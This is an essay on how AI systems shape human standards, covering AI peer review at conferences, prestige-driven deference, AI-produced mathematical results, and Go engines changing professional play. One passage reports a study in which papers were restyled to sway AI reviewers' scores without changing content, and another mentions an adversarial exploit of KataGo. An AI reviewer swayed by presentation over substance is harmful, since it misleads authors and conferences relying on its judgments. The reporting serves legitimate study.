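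A community could reasonably want an AI reviewer for the errors it finds, yet come to give correctness more weight relative to significance as a result. At AAAI-26 the effect was probably small, since only 13.8 per cent of the committee members who responded said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. But the same system reviewed every paper, so any effect would have shifted the whole conference in the same direction.

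### Human reviewers are noisy and biased too

Human reviewing of conference papers is unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Because human reviewers apply their standard so inconsistently, it may hardly seem worth protecting from an AI.

AI may review papers better than humans do. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, 60.0 per cent of the criticisms from a system built on GPT-5.2 passed, compared with 48.2 per cent of those from the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the issues that AI reviewers raised did not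 appear in any human review.

AI reviewers can also have familiar human faults, such as judging a paper by its authors' institution. *When AI reviews science* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI referee assessed identical papers with an added sentence that placed the authors in either a world-leading lab or a lesser-known institution. The less prestigious label lowered the assessment of 88 per cent of the papers, and this drop was more than four times as large as the rise from the prestigious label.

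As with rival schools and copies of one tutor, though, the size of reviewers' biases matters less than whether they all point the same way. Suppose that half of the reviewers in the journal example favour AI-assisted work by 0.2 of a standard deviation and the other half dislike it by the same amount, with one reviewer deciding each paper. The first half accept 32 per cent of AI-assisted submissions and the second half accept 19 per cent. Together they accept 25.4 per cent, compared with 25 per cent of human work, so the AI-assisted share barely changes, from 30 per cent of submissions to 30.4 per cent of accepted work. Individual authors still suffer, because the decision depends on who reads their paper. If all the reviewers shared the first group's preference, the share would rise to 35 per cent, and adding more reviewers of the same kind would not reduce it.

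Random error in reviewers' scores weakens the effect of a bias they share. If chance contributed as much to the scores as quality did, a preference for AI-assisted work worth 0.2 of the spread in quality would raise that work's share to 34 per cent, compared with 35 per cent if chance played no part. Replacing inconsistent human reviewers with a consistent AI would make decisions fairer to individual authors, but any bias in the AI would have its full effect.

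In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, two AI reviewers raised the same issue 21 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for two human reviewers. The three AI systems in the study came from different companies. This overlap doesn't show that the systems share a bias, but it suggests that a panel of different AI systems would provide less independent judgment than its size implies.

Human reviewers in the same field also share biases, because they share teachers, fashions and a respect for famous institutions. Some of these biases have lasted for generations, whereas developers can correct a shared AI bias everywhere at once. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the scientists' own preferences, and it predicted those preferences better than leading AI judges did, and better than one reviewer's ratings predicted another's. This kind of correction needs a human standard, and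 it works less well the more the AI has influenced that standard.

### Writing for the judge, and training the next one

Authors adapt to whoever judges them, and some respondents at AAAI-26 worried that people would start writing papers to please an AI. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether presentation alone could affect AI reviewers. AI systems rewrote 120 conference papers in different styles, with instructions to preserve the scientific content, and five AI reviewers scored the versions. Presentation changed the scores, but the size and sometimes the direction of the effect depended on which AI was reviewing.

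This variation gives authors some protection from the pressure to conform. An author who doesn't know which system will review her paper has no single style to aim at. If one system reviewed for every conference in her field, she and everyone else in the field could learn from a few rejections which style it scores highly.

In *Are we still able to recognize pearls?*, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) fear that AI reviewing will reward standardised research and penalise unconventional work. Their experiments test how well software can detect AI reviews, so this remains a prediction. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some relevant evidence in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, which shows that an AI reviewer's judgments narrow when it learns from another AI.

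In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on ICLR's official reviews from 2018 to 2023 and had it review papers from 2024. They then trained successors on different mixtures of the official 2024 reviews and the first model's reviews. The successor trained only on AI reviews gave fewer low ratings than the one trained only on official reviews. It rated 11.2 per cent of papers 3, compared with 20.1 per cent for the other model, and 40.0 per cent of papers 6, compared with 33.4 per cent. Its separate reviews of the same paper were about 11 per cent more alike, and its reviews of different papers were about 5 per cent less varied.

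Much of the narrowing appeared once a third of the training reviews came from the AI, so a modest amount of AI reviewing might be enough to cause it. But the effects were small, and larger models might behave differently. A narrower range of judgments also doesn't show that the reviewer had come to prefer any particular kind of paper.

Ho and colleagues got a more hopeful result when they took a model that had already learned partly from AI reviews and trained it again on official reviews alone. Its judgments became about as varied as those of a model that had never seen the AI's reviews. When they instead trained it on AI reviews again, its judgments narrowed more than those of a model that had not learned from AI reviews before. Developers who want to reverse the narrowing will therefore need a continuing supply of human reviews, but by Emi's count fewer than half of the ICLR 2026 reviews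 had no AI involvement.

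## How does a record of success become authority over standards?

The mathematician whose opinions carry the most weight in her field has that influence largely because she has proved hard theorems. Her colleagues read her papers first, take up problems she mentions and repeat what she says about which results are deep. An AI with a similar record could likewise gain similar authority without anyone appointing it, whereas a conference has to decide to use an AI reviewer.

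### Why people copy more than the skill

Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, argue that beginners do best to copy the most skilful people. Beginners often can't tell who those people are, but they can see whom others watch and defer to, and copy them. Henrich and Gil-White call this freely given deference prestige, and distinguish it from dominance, which depends on force or threats. The imagined AI mathematician threatens nobody, so any standing it had would be prestige.

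A beginner also doesn't know which of a successful person's habits caused the success. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) gives the example of a hunter who may owe his success to his tracking, his bows or how well he sleeps. Copying everything he does is a sensible way to pick up the habits that matter, even if it sometimes means copying useless ones, such as wearing a magic charm. Mathematicians who admire an AI's proofs might likewise adopt its taste for large classifications, whether or not that taste helped it prove anything.

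*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes a case from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, judged that K16, the eighth move in one opening sequence, was worse than the alternatives. K16 had been growing in popularity and had a respectable win rate, but it vanished from professional play shortly after his verdict. He may well have been right, but once professionals stopped playing the move, their games provided no new evidence about whether he was.

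Experiments give the theory mixed support. In one that Jiménez and Mesoudi review, adults designed virtual arrowheads over three hunting seasons and could copy other players' designs. They tended to copy the designs that others had spent longest looking at. Viewing time was unrelated to success, but even in the last season, when players could also see each design's score, they relied on viewing time and scores about equally.

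The evidence that deference spreads from one subject to another is weaker. In the only experiment on this that Jiménez and Mesoudi found, small children copied the preferences of an adult whom bystanders had watched closely, but only for the kind of thing (food or artefacts) she was choosing while they watched. This is some reassurance that people won't defer to celebrities about vaccines. But deference may spread more easily in mathematics, where proving a theorem and judging its importance look like parts of the same subject. In another study, art experts liked pictures more when they believed the pictures belonged to the Museum of Modern Art in New York, while this belief made little difference to laypeople. Expertise may therefore offer little protection against deference where no answer is plainly correct.

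People who would never defer to an AI can also adopt its ideas from prestigious people who use it. Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023), in *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, analysed 3.45 million games from 1971 to 2019. In the Najdorf Sicilian opening, the popularity of a small pawn move, h3, rose and fell with the top 50 players' results with it. Strong chess programs had introduced such pawn moves, and top players often have teams that study the programs' suggestions. The idea probably passed from the programs to the top players and then to everyone else, although Lappo and colleagues found the link to top players' results in only one of the three positions they modelled.

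### When is deference rational?

Deferring to a good record is often the right thing to do. Suppose several people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and neither answer is more likely at the outset. If a person is right with probability p, the best rule gives that person's answer the weight

ln(p / (1 − p))

which is the logarithm of the odds that they are right. The rule adds up the weights on each side and picks the heavier side. It uses logarithms because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

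An AI that is right 95 per cent of the time has odds of 19 to 1 and a weight of 2.94. A peer who is right 70 per cent of the time has a weight of 0.85.

| Peers who disagree with the AI | Their combined weight | Chance that the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 89% |
| 2 | 1.69 | 78% |
| 3 | 2.54 | 60% |
| 4 | 3.39 | 39% |

A mathematician is therefore reasoning well if she sides with the AI against three colleagues about whether a lemma is true. She should change sides if a fourth colleague agrees with the three.

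The rule requires independent judgements, which several AI systems may not provide. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models and asking them to find mistakes. He finds their objections useful but doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive, because their errors are not independent. Someone who counted three copies of the AI as three independent judges would give them a combined weight of 8.83, enough to outvote ten peers. If the copies always agree, their combined weight should be 2.94, the same as that of one copy.

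A harder problem is that the AI's 95 per cent accuracy was measured on questions with checkable answers. Suppose it is right only 55 per cent of the time about which of two true theorems is more important. Its weight on that question would then be 0.20, less than a quarter of a peer's. Anyone who kept using 2.94 would give its opinion almost fifteen times the influence it should have, and might never find out, because overrating a theorem may never cause trouble in later proofs, as a false lemma eventually does.

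An AI could also build a record of judging importance, as Scientific Judge did by predicting citations. But citations reflect what a community came to value, and deference to the AI can change that. Suppose the AI's verdicts match the field's later opinion 55 per cent of the time. If the field then starts to adopt the AI's verdict in half of all cases and judges the rest as before, the AI's measured accuracy rises to 77.5 per cent. Its weight under the log-odds rule rises to 1.24, more than a peer's, although its judgement has not improved. People who follow the rule then have a reason to defer to the AI even more.

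### How success attracts more success

Sociologists use the term "cumulative advantage" for the tendency of early success to bring attention and resources, which then bring more success. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested it in the Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors could not see other people's choices. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where every song started with zero downloads, and saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

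When visitors could see the counts, the popular songs became more popular and the unpopular ones less so. The most popular songs also differed between worlds. One song that ranked 26th among visitors who chose without the counts came first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, since the songs those independent visitors liked best rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well. For the songs in between, early luck could greatly affect their rank. If the same holds for theorems, a dominant AI's reputation could determine which of many good works people remember, but it wouldn't make them admire poor work.

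The effect can last as long as a career. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose stars lived. After a star's death, collaborators published much less in the field. People who had never worked with the star published over 8 per cent more, and their papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to be highly cited.

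Few of the stars could have blocked outsiders through control of grants or journals. Outsiders seem mostly to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leader. A star can therefore narrow a field without doing anything wrong, and the star's death lets other people enter. If each new version of an AI inherits the old one's name, strengths and reputation, outsiders might never enter.

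### What AI proved in 2026

AI systems built a strong record in mathematics within months. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin said in an interview published in December 2025 that AI was useful mainly for writing and transcription. In August 2026 he said that the best models surpassed him on some tasks.

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He believed that the number could grow only very slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements in which the number grows like n raised to a fixed power above 1. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026) works out a version in which the power exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess refutes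 the conjecture.

By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed, is false in three or more dimensions. Tao commented in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was very quick to check but very unlikely to be found by brute-force search. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, an event that became known as the "Mathpocalypse" (*Calabi-Yau at 50*, 2026).

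The most famous result followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had accepted the proof.

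Two more results came in December. Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The paper constructs an operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space that maps no nontrivial closed subspace into itself, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explained in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* An OpenAI model then constructed exotic four-dimensional spheres, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but never smoothly. GeekRadar covered this in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

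Apart from the Riemann hypothesis, all the named results are counterexamples, and mathematicians had already said that this affects how they value a result. Timothy Gowers misheard the news in May and thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He was relieved to learn that the result was a disproof, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea. Thomas Bloom asked what the disproof had taught mathematicians about the problem, and concluded that it showed how much number theory could contribute but lacked the new geometric tools a proof would probably have brought.

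Neither doubted the achievement. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation. He also expected AI to soon solve many problems in ways that would be hard to explain away afterwards. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came six months later.

### What mathematicians say this does to their standards

Many mathematicians now say that proving a hard theorem is a worse guide to good mathematics than it used to be. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that difficulty and significance used to go together, so mathematicians could mostly rely on a familiar way of keeping score to settle questions of value. AI has broken that link, and he thinks they must now decide openly what matters to them, a task he describes in one heading as "Moving the Goalposts Is Our Job". He compares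 proofs to gold after the invention of alchemy, when nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating if they lowered its price.

Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, similarly writes that mathematicians have no consensus on their goals and have used theorem-proving as an incomplete stand-in for their values. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, gives an example of how poor a stand-in it could be. He once announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on a slide, hoping that somebody younger would write out the proof. He now thinks that claiming the result removed the incentive for anyone to do so. A large release of AI theorems could similarly discourage people who might have explained the same mathematics better.

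The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is much more hostile. It describes the proof as part of a "new value system" that puts technical validity above clarity and understanding. It says the hypothesis was valuable because it guided the development of large areas of mathematics, and that the AI proof does not advance understanding in the same way. This resembles Tao's older test of whether a piece of mathematics leads to more good mathematics, but it is early to apply that test to a proof announced two weeks ago.

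In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), an essay on the mathematicians' blog Proofs and Prompts, András Juhász, by contrast, thinks the aim should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether people or machines make the discoveries. He also thinks nobody should keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

These reactions count against the idea that success gives an AI authority. In the earlier example of two qualities, A and B, prestige would lead the community to give more weight to A, the AI's strength. Braverman's comparison with gold suggests the opposite, because A loses value once the AI can supply any amount of it, and the community turns to B. The opinions published so far fit Braverman's comparison better, but they come from people who chose to write during a crisis, and they mostly concern what mathematicians deserve credit for. Nobody seems to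 have studied whether mathematicians now rank the same old theorems differently.

### Do people discount an AI's achievements?

Some institutions and individuals hesitate to give AI work full credit. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. Its president, Martin Bridson, says it has not decided whether to pay, because the rules date from "a pre-AI era" (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) would subtract from a human author's credit everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if the author did it by hand. The author would keep credit for such things as choosing the problem or creating a concept.

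Guo's rule keeps the AI from gaining prestige, but it ties the human standard to what the AI can do. Each time a new model masters a skill, people stop earning credit for it. Litt warns against rewarding theory-building or exposition merely because AI is still worse at them, since models improve faster than universities adapt.

Withholding credit doesn't stop people from using the work, either. Idrissi sees no good reason to let a machine prove a lemma but forbid it to prove the main theorem. People can accept a computer-checked proof without trusting its author, and *Calabi-Yau at 50* describes trust in mathematics as moving from the referee to the Lean compiler. Mathematicians around the world have also spent months trying to digest OpenAI's October papers. In the arrowhead experiment, people took their cue simply from how long others had looked. A student who hears AI papers discussed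 at every seminar in her department could take those papers as models, even if the speakers resent them.

### Is choosing a problem still a human job?

Solving a problem is different from deciding that it is worth solving. Every result that *Calabi-Yau at 50* tabulates began with mathematicians who cared about the question. Braverman holds that AI can help explore and evaluate questions but cannot decide what matters to people. On this view, the AI's record gives it authority over what is true, while mathematicians still decide which questions are important.

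But what gets solved affects their choices. Suppose mathematicians list 100 open problems, half of which call for quality A and half for quality B, and an AI solves 30 of the A problems and 10 of the B problems. The mathematicians chose the problems evenly, but three-quarters of the new theorems, and so of the new examples for students, are strong in A. Litt observed in May that the best autonomous AI mathematics had come from working through entire problem lists, and suggested that this might help focus people's attention in future. *From Solvers to Research* reports Tao's warning that optimising for achievements that are easy to benchmark may separate the goals of mathematics from one another.

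A solver that readily answers questions could also change the kind of questions people ask. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, who imagined an oracle that could settle any statement but could not make definitions. A mathematician would immediately ask it a thousand questions, he wrote, and the result would be very different from modern mathematics. People would still make the definitions, but they would do so while looking at a thousand answers instead of while struggling with one problem for years.

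Choosing problems may not remain a human speciality either. Gowers expects AI to become good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions before long. If an AI that had already solved the most famous problems then suggested new ones, mathematicians would have the same reason to listen to it as to an eminent colleague.

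## What did superhuman programs do to the standards of Go?

Go professionals have spent about ten years studying with programs that can beat any of them. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Leela, the first strong program that professionals could run themselves, came out in February 2017, and better ones soon followed. Players have kept move-by-move records of important games for centuries. Go is therefore one of the longest natural experiments on how superhuman AI affects a practice, and probably the best documented.

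### How a program judges a move

Go players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and a stone stays where it is unless the opponent surrounds and captures it. Whoever encloses more of the board wins. Most games begin in the corners, where two edges of the board already form part of the enclosure. Over the centuries, players have worked out standard corner sequences, called joseki, that leave both sides about equally well off. Joseki are part of Go's canon because players teach them to beginners, play them in important matches, and drop any that turn out to favour one side.

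Before 2016, players relied on experience and argument to judge whether a sequence was balanced. A Go program, or engine, estimates each side's chance of winning from any position. If the best move would leave Black with a 52 per cent chance and Black plays one that leaves 47, the move has lost Black five percentage points. The engine gives no reason for its estimate, so players have to work out why a move is bad.

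### What changed on the board

Researchers have measured the change in professional play in several ways, with results that seem to conflict.

| What they measured | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First eight moves in a corner | 2003–2021 | Variety fell sharply after 2017 |
| Quality and novelty of the first 60 moves | 1950–2021 | Quality was nearly flat until 2016, then both rose |
| First two moves of the game | 1600–2024 | Change was fast in 2018, then slowed again |
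| Tension across the board | 1980–2026 | It rose from 2008 and peaked in 2016–2019 |

After Leela's release, professional players relied more heavily on a few corner patterns. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 70,000 professional games. For about 15 years before the release, the four most common corner patterns made up 8 to 13 per cent of play. Their share then rose to 37 per cent, and the new leading pattern went from almost 0 to 18.7 per cent. A standard index of concentration, the sum of the squares of all the patterns' shares, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. This is equivalent to going from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

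The strongest players converged most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8 per cent of corner play by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6 per cent for the bottom tenth. In 2003, the same patterns made up 4.0 and 2.5 per cent. Choi and colleagues suggest that the best players could make more sense of the engine's unexplained suggestions, and that they had nobody else to learn from. Expertise in Go did not protect players from the engine's influence, though beginners may be easier to influence in general. The study has no comparison group of players without engines, but engines are by far the most likely cause because concentration rose abruptly after a long period of stability.

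Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, asked whether professionals' decisions had also improved. They used KataGo, a leading open-source engine, to evaluate 5.8 million moves, comparing the win probability after each move with the win probability after the engine's choice. Decision quality barely changed for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016. Players also began to depart from all previously recorded sequences of moves earlier in the game.

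Before 2016, the first move in a game that departed from earlier recorded games was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, these first new moves improved by 1.11 points and the others by 0.60, which nearly closed the gap. But each game has only one first new move, so the other moves account for nearly all of the total improvement.

Play could become more alike in the study by Choi and colleagues and newer in the one by Shin and colleagues because the first compared players' choices within one corner, while the second compared the whole board with past games. If players used only 20 patterns in each of the four corners, there would still be 160,000 combinations, more than the number of games in any of these studies. Two players could therefore produce a new game by combining four common corner patterns.

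### Why the longer histories look calmer

In his history of Go openings, Beheim found only a modest and short-lived disruption from AI. He analysed 118,348 games played since 1600, looking mainly at the first two moves. If mirror images and rotations count as the same, there are 16,902 possible pairs of first moves. Players have used only 256 of them, and eight cover 90 per cent of games. Variety in these moves reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo, and rose moderately when Go engines arrived. A much larger upheaval came in the early 1930s, when young professionals tried radically new openings, most of which later disappeared.

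Beheim's measure could show a "short-lived" disruption even if the change in play was permanent, because it compares each year's moves with the previous year's. If an opening had jumped from 10 to 60 per cent of games in 2018 and stayed there, the measure would have spiked in 2018 and then returned to normal. The return to normal therefore shows that players stopped changing their openings so quickly, whether or not they went back to the old ones.

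Beheim has better evidence that the change was modest. No new family of openings appeared after AlphaGo, and engines trained without any human games arrived at much the same openings as people. The engines' play mostly confirmed the human canon for the first few moves. It differed more in the moves that followed, which Choi and colleagues studied.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examines how much different parts of the board depend on one another. The researchers treated groups of stones and contested areas as a network. Two groups or areas are strongly linked if an extra stone somewhere on the board tends to change who is likely to control both. The researchers calculated a single number, called tension, from all the links. When tension is high, a player can hardly settle one fight without affecting several others.

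In top professional games, tension was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its old level. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo, so something else must have started it. Cerioli and colleagues point to programs that appeared around 2006, which were much weaker than professionals. Other developments, such as online play, might also have contributed. The dating is rough because each four-year period contains only about 150 games. Shin and colleagues found no comparable improvement in the quality of openings between 2008 and 2016.

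Higher tension is a difference in style and does not by itself mean better play. Random moves produce very high tension, and so do beginners, who get into many small fights. Tension falls as amateurs improve, so the rise among professionals is the opposite of what ordinary improvement would produce. It also brought their play closer to that of Leela Zero, one of the first superhuman engines that anyone could download. This is some of the best evidence that players adopted an engine's style as well as its corner patterns. However, the measure itself depends on an engine, because it uses KataGo's estimates of who controls each part of the board.

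Chess players faced superhuman programs about two decades before Go players did. According to Beheim, human skill rose noticeably after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, especially among young players in the early 2000s. Later engines had no clear disruptive effect, and openings changed gradually. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, came to play many of the openings people already preferred, in roughly the same proportions. Beheim thinks Go may now be at the end of a similar spike. One difference between the games is that tension rises with skill in chess, so a tenser style could simply reflect stronger players, whereas in Go it could not.

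### Did players improve, or memorise the answers?

A game of Go lasts around 240 moves, but Shin and colleagues analysed only the first 60, because people's learning from AI seemed to be concentrated there. The competitive player tuesdaybornwhale, in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, considers this a fatal weakness. An earlier study by a related team had found no improvement after move 60, when most games are decided. By tuesdaybornwhale's estimate, a player in a typical tournament game makes at most five to ten real decisions in the first 60 moves and plays the rest of them from memory. On this view, professionals have memorised the engine's joseki but are otherwise no better than before.

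Shin and colleagues tested for memorisation in several ways. They removed the moves that matched the engine's first choice, about 40 per cent of the total, and the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although by move 21 nearly every game had reached a position that was new to the database. Players' replies to opponents who had just departed from the engine's choice had improved too. To check whether players' new ideas came from the engine, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between engines to the historical record. Players still departed from the record earlier in the game than they used to.

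tuesdaybornwhale replies that these tests suit chess better than Go. Chess players can memorise whole positions, but Go players memorise corners separately. In one of tuesdaybornwhale's own practice games, the position was new to a database of 80,000 games by move 7. At move 36, neither player had yet made a move that they had not memorised in its local setting. There are also usually more than ten early moves that an engine rates almost equally, and strong players know many of them, so a move that differs from the engine's first choice may still come from memory.

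This seriously weakens the tests, but players may still have learnt more than sequences. Choosing which memorised sequence suits the rest of the board is a skill. In an interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse says this is what players really learnt from the engines. They realised that they could break off any standard sequence early if another part of the board mattered more. He thinks professionals now rely more on general principles in the opening and less on long memorised lines.

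Measuring play by win probability could also partly explain why no improvement appears after move 60. On an empty board, giving White one extra point as compensation for moving second raises White's estimated chance of winning from 44 to 60 per cent on tuesdaybornwhale's computer. Losing a point changes the estimate much less once a player's chance has fallen to 10 per cent. Late positions are more often lopsided, so players could be losing fewer points than they used to with little effect on their win probabilities. tuesdaybornwhale acknowledges this flaw but considers it minor when comparing moves from the same stage of the game. It would still make a real late-game improvement harder to detect.

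Points lost in close games would be a better measure. Cerioli and colleagues counted errors that cost more than three points while both sides still had at least a 10 per cent chance of winning. Professionals who played after 2016 made almost no such errors in the first 40 moves. Their error rate was about 5 to 10 per cent between moves 80 and 150, and approached 15 per cent between moves 170 and 190. This fits the claim that players do best where they can prepare, but fatigue and time pressure could also explain it. The study doesn't report the same count for professionals before 2016, so it doesn't show whether late play has changed.

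A 2026 match offers evidence for both sides. Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which Morse values at about 18 points. Shin lost the first game and won the other two. In the second, he survived a fight in the late middle game, which supports the view that top players have improved beyond the opening. But he had also come through a complicated corner fight in that game by playing a joseki whose answers he had memorised from KataGo. He won the third by 11.5 points, so he gave up only about 7 of his 18. Morse calls this an astonishing result, though he notes that KataGo was not set to play as aggressively as it can in handicap games. The match also involved only one exceptional player, who had a head start, so it can't show how professionals in general have changed.

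### What players say they gained and lost

None of these studies asked players what they admire. The best evidence on that is players' own accounts, which disagree. Michelle Kim interviewed several players for MIT Technology Review in February 2026. In a passage copied to a computer-chess forum (towforce, 2026, *Article*), Lee Sedol says he learnt Go as an art and that it has become a "mind sport". "If you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art," he says. Another top player says AI seems to think in a higher dimension. Players train to reproduce the engine's moves even when they don't understand them, according to a sentence from Kim's article quoted by Kottke in *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think*.

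A summary of the article, Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, adds that Shin Jinseo's moves match the engine's choice more than 37 per cent of the time. This doesn't prove that he copies the engine. In the data that Shin and colleagues analysed, about 40 per cent of professionals' early moves matched KataGo's first choice, and most of the years covered came before AlphaGo. The two figures probably use different stages of the game and different settings, so they aren't directly comparable, but they do show that strong players and engines often agree without any copying. As an example of how professionals study, an amateur commenting on Karlsson's website recommends watching the professional Michael Redmond, who explores the engine's suggested variations in depth and relates them to similar positions he has seen.

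Morse thinks Go's culture has largely improved, at least for people who use engines well. He might guess that a different move would have gained half a point, find that the engine scores it as losing three, and then try to work out why. In the past, he would probably have had to travel to Asia to find enough strong players to answer such questions. But he complains that weaker players are now far too confident that a move is right because the engine rates it highly, and he thinks the most harmful attitude is to treat Go as a set of answers to look up. Before engines, he would leave a lost game with only a guess about what to try next time, which made the game an exploration.

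Lee and Morse agree that using AI as an answer sheet is dangerous, but they disagree about how widespread the practice is. Neither is an ideal witness to the change. Lee retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, and Morse took up the game only after that match, without ever knowing the culture that Lee misses.

The Go teacher Ashe Vazquez Nuñez gives a darker account in a LessWrong essay about how Go players disempower themselves. *We will happily disempower ourselves* (Collins, 2026) quotes her description of students who secretly used engines during online games, mainly out of idle curiosity and laziness. They would begin a normal game, get stuck on a difficult move, and look at the engine running on a second screen. Unlike MacIntyre's child, who at first plays chess only for candy, they had chosen to study the game, and many still gave up the part of it that only they could do. But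 they were students at one school, so their behaviour is weak evidence about professionals.

### Which routes did the engines use?

All four routes operated in Go, and they are hard to separate because one program could serve all of them. Engines supplied examples, including a corner pattern that professionals had almost never played. Players learn from engines by training and reviewing their games with them. They also use engines to judge moves, since an engine can give every move a numerical rating. Some broadcasts now show the engine's win probability and score estimate during play, so spectators can see how it rates a move before any commentator has explained it.

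AlphaGo established AI's reputation in Go by beating Lee in March 2016, but players could not run it themselves. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) quotes Lee's later description of AI as an "entity that cannot be defeated". Choi and colleagues dated the change in corner play from February 2017, when players first had a strong program to consult. If reputation and a few famous games had been enough, most of the change would probably have come before then. The timing suggests that teaching and judging mattered more, although yearly figures are too coarse to settle it.

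Top players do not always defer to the engines. In published commentaries, Shin Jinseo sometimes says that KataGo's recommended move is an error and that another is correct. Morse also thinks that when top players play one another, they no longer apply most of what they learn from playing against engines. A human opponent may go wrong in a complicated position that an engine would handle easily.

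The engines also changed how players judge old work. A joseki that professionals once considered fair to both sides may now look like a loss for one of them, even though its moves are the same. This is drift in the strict sense, but the players have good reason for it, because engines that reject the sequence win.

### Why Go is an easy case

The result of a Go game tests a player's judgment without depending on anyone's taste, including the engine's. In 2022 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo by exploiting a weakness that researchers had found by training another program to defeat it. KataGo misjudged large groups of stones connected in a ring, so its win probabilities in such positions were badly wrong, and its losses made this obvious to everybody. Its developers then trained it on positions of this kind, and Morse says that the trick no longer works. If a program consistently misjudged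 which novels were good, no game result could reveal the error.

The engines' training also doesn't depend on what players admire. Developers train them through self-play to win, and in KataGo's case also to gain points. An engine's results would be the same if every professional hated its openings, so it lacks the imagined AI mathematician's incentive to change the standard. Corner play still converged, because a strong source that never adapts to its audience was enough to cause this, much as in the model where human authors imitate an AI with a fixed style.

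Even in Go, where winning provides an outside check, players may have converged more than they needed to in order to win. If an engine rates ten early moves as almost equal, a player who wants to win has little reason to prefer the first on the list. Concentrating on a few patterns does have practical benefits, since familiar lines save time and make mistakes less likely. Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later game, where preparation helps less. But the researchers also think that players put the engine's ratings above their own styles and preferences. Beheim notes that engines' advice ignores elegance, excitement and how tiring a position is to play, because their only objective is to win. If players once considered those qualities when choosing moves, they could have stopped without losing any more games.

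In mathematics, a proof checker can settle whether a theorem is true, but not whether it is important or beautiful. Fiction has no such check. Mathematicians may also need decades to learn that a fashionable line of work leads nowhere, whereas a Go player who follows a bad fashion can lose the same afternoon.

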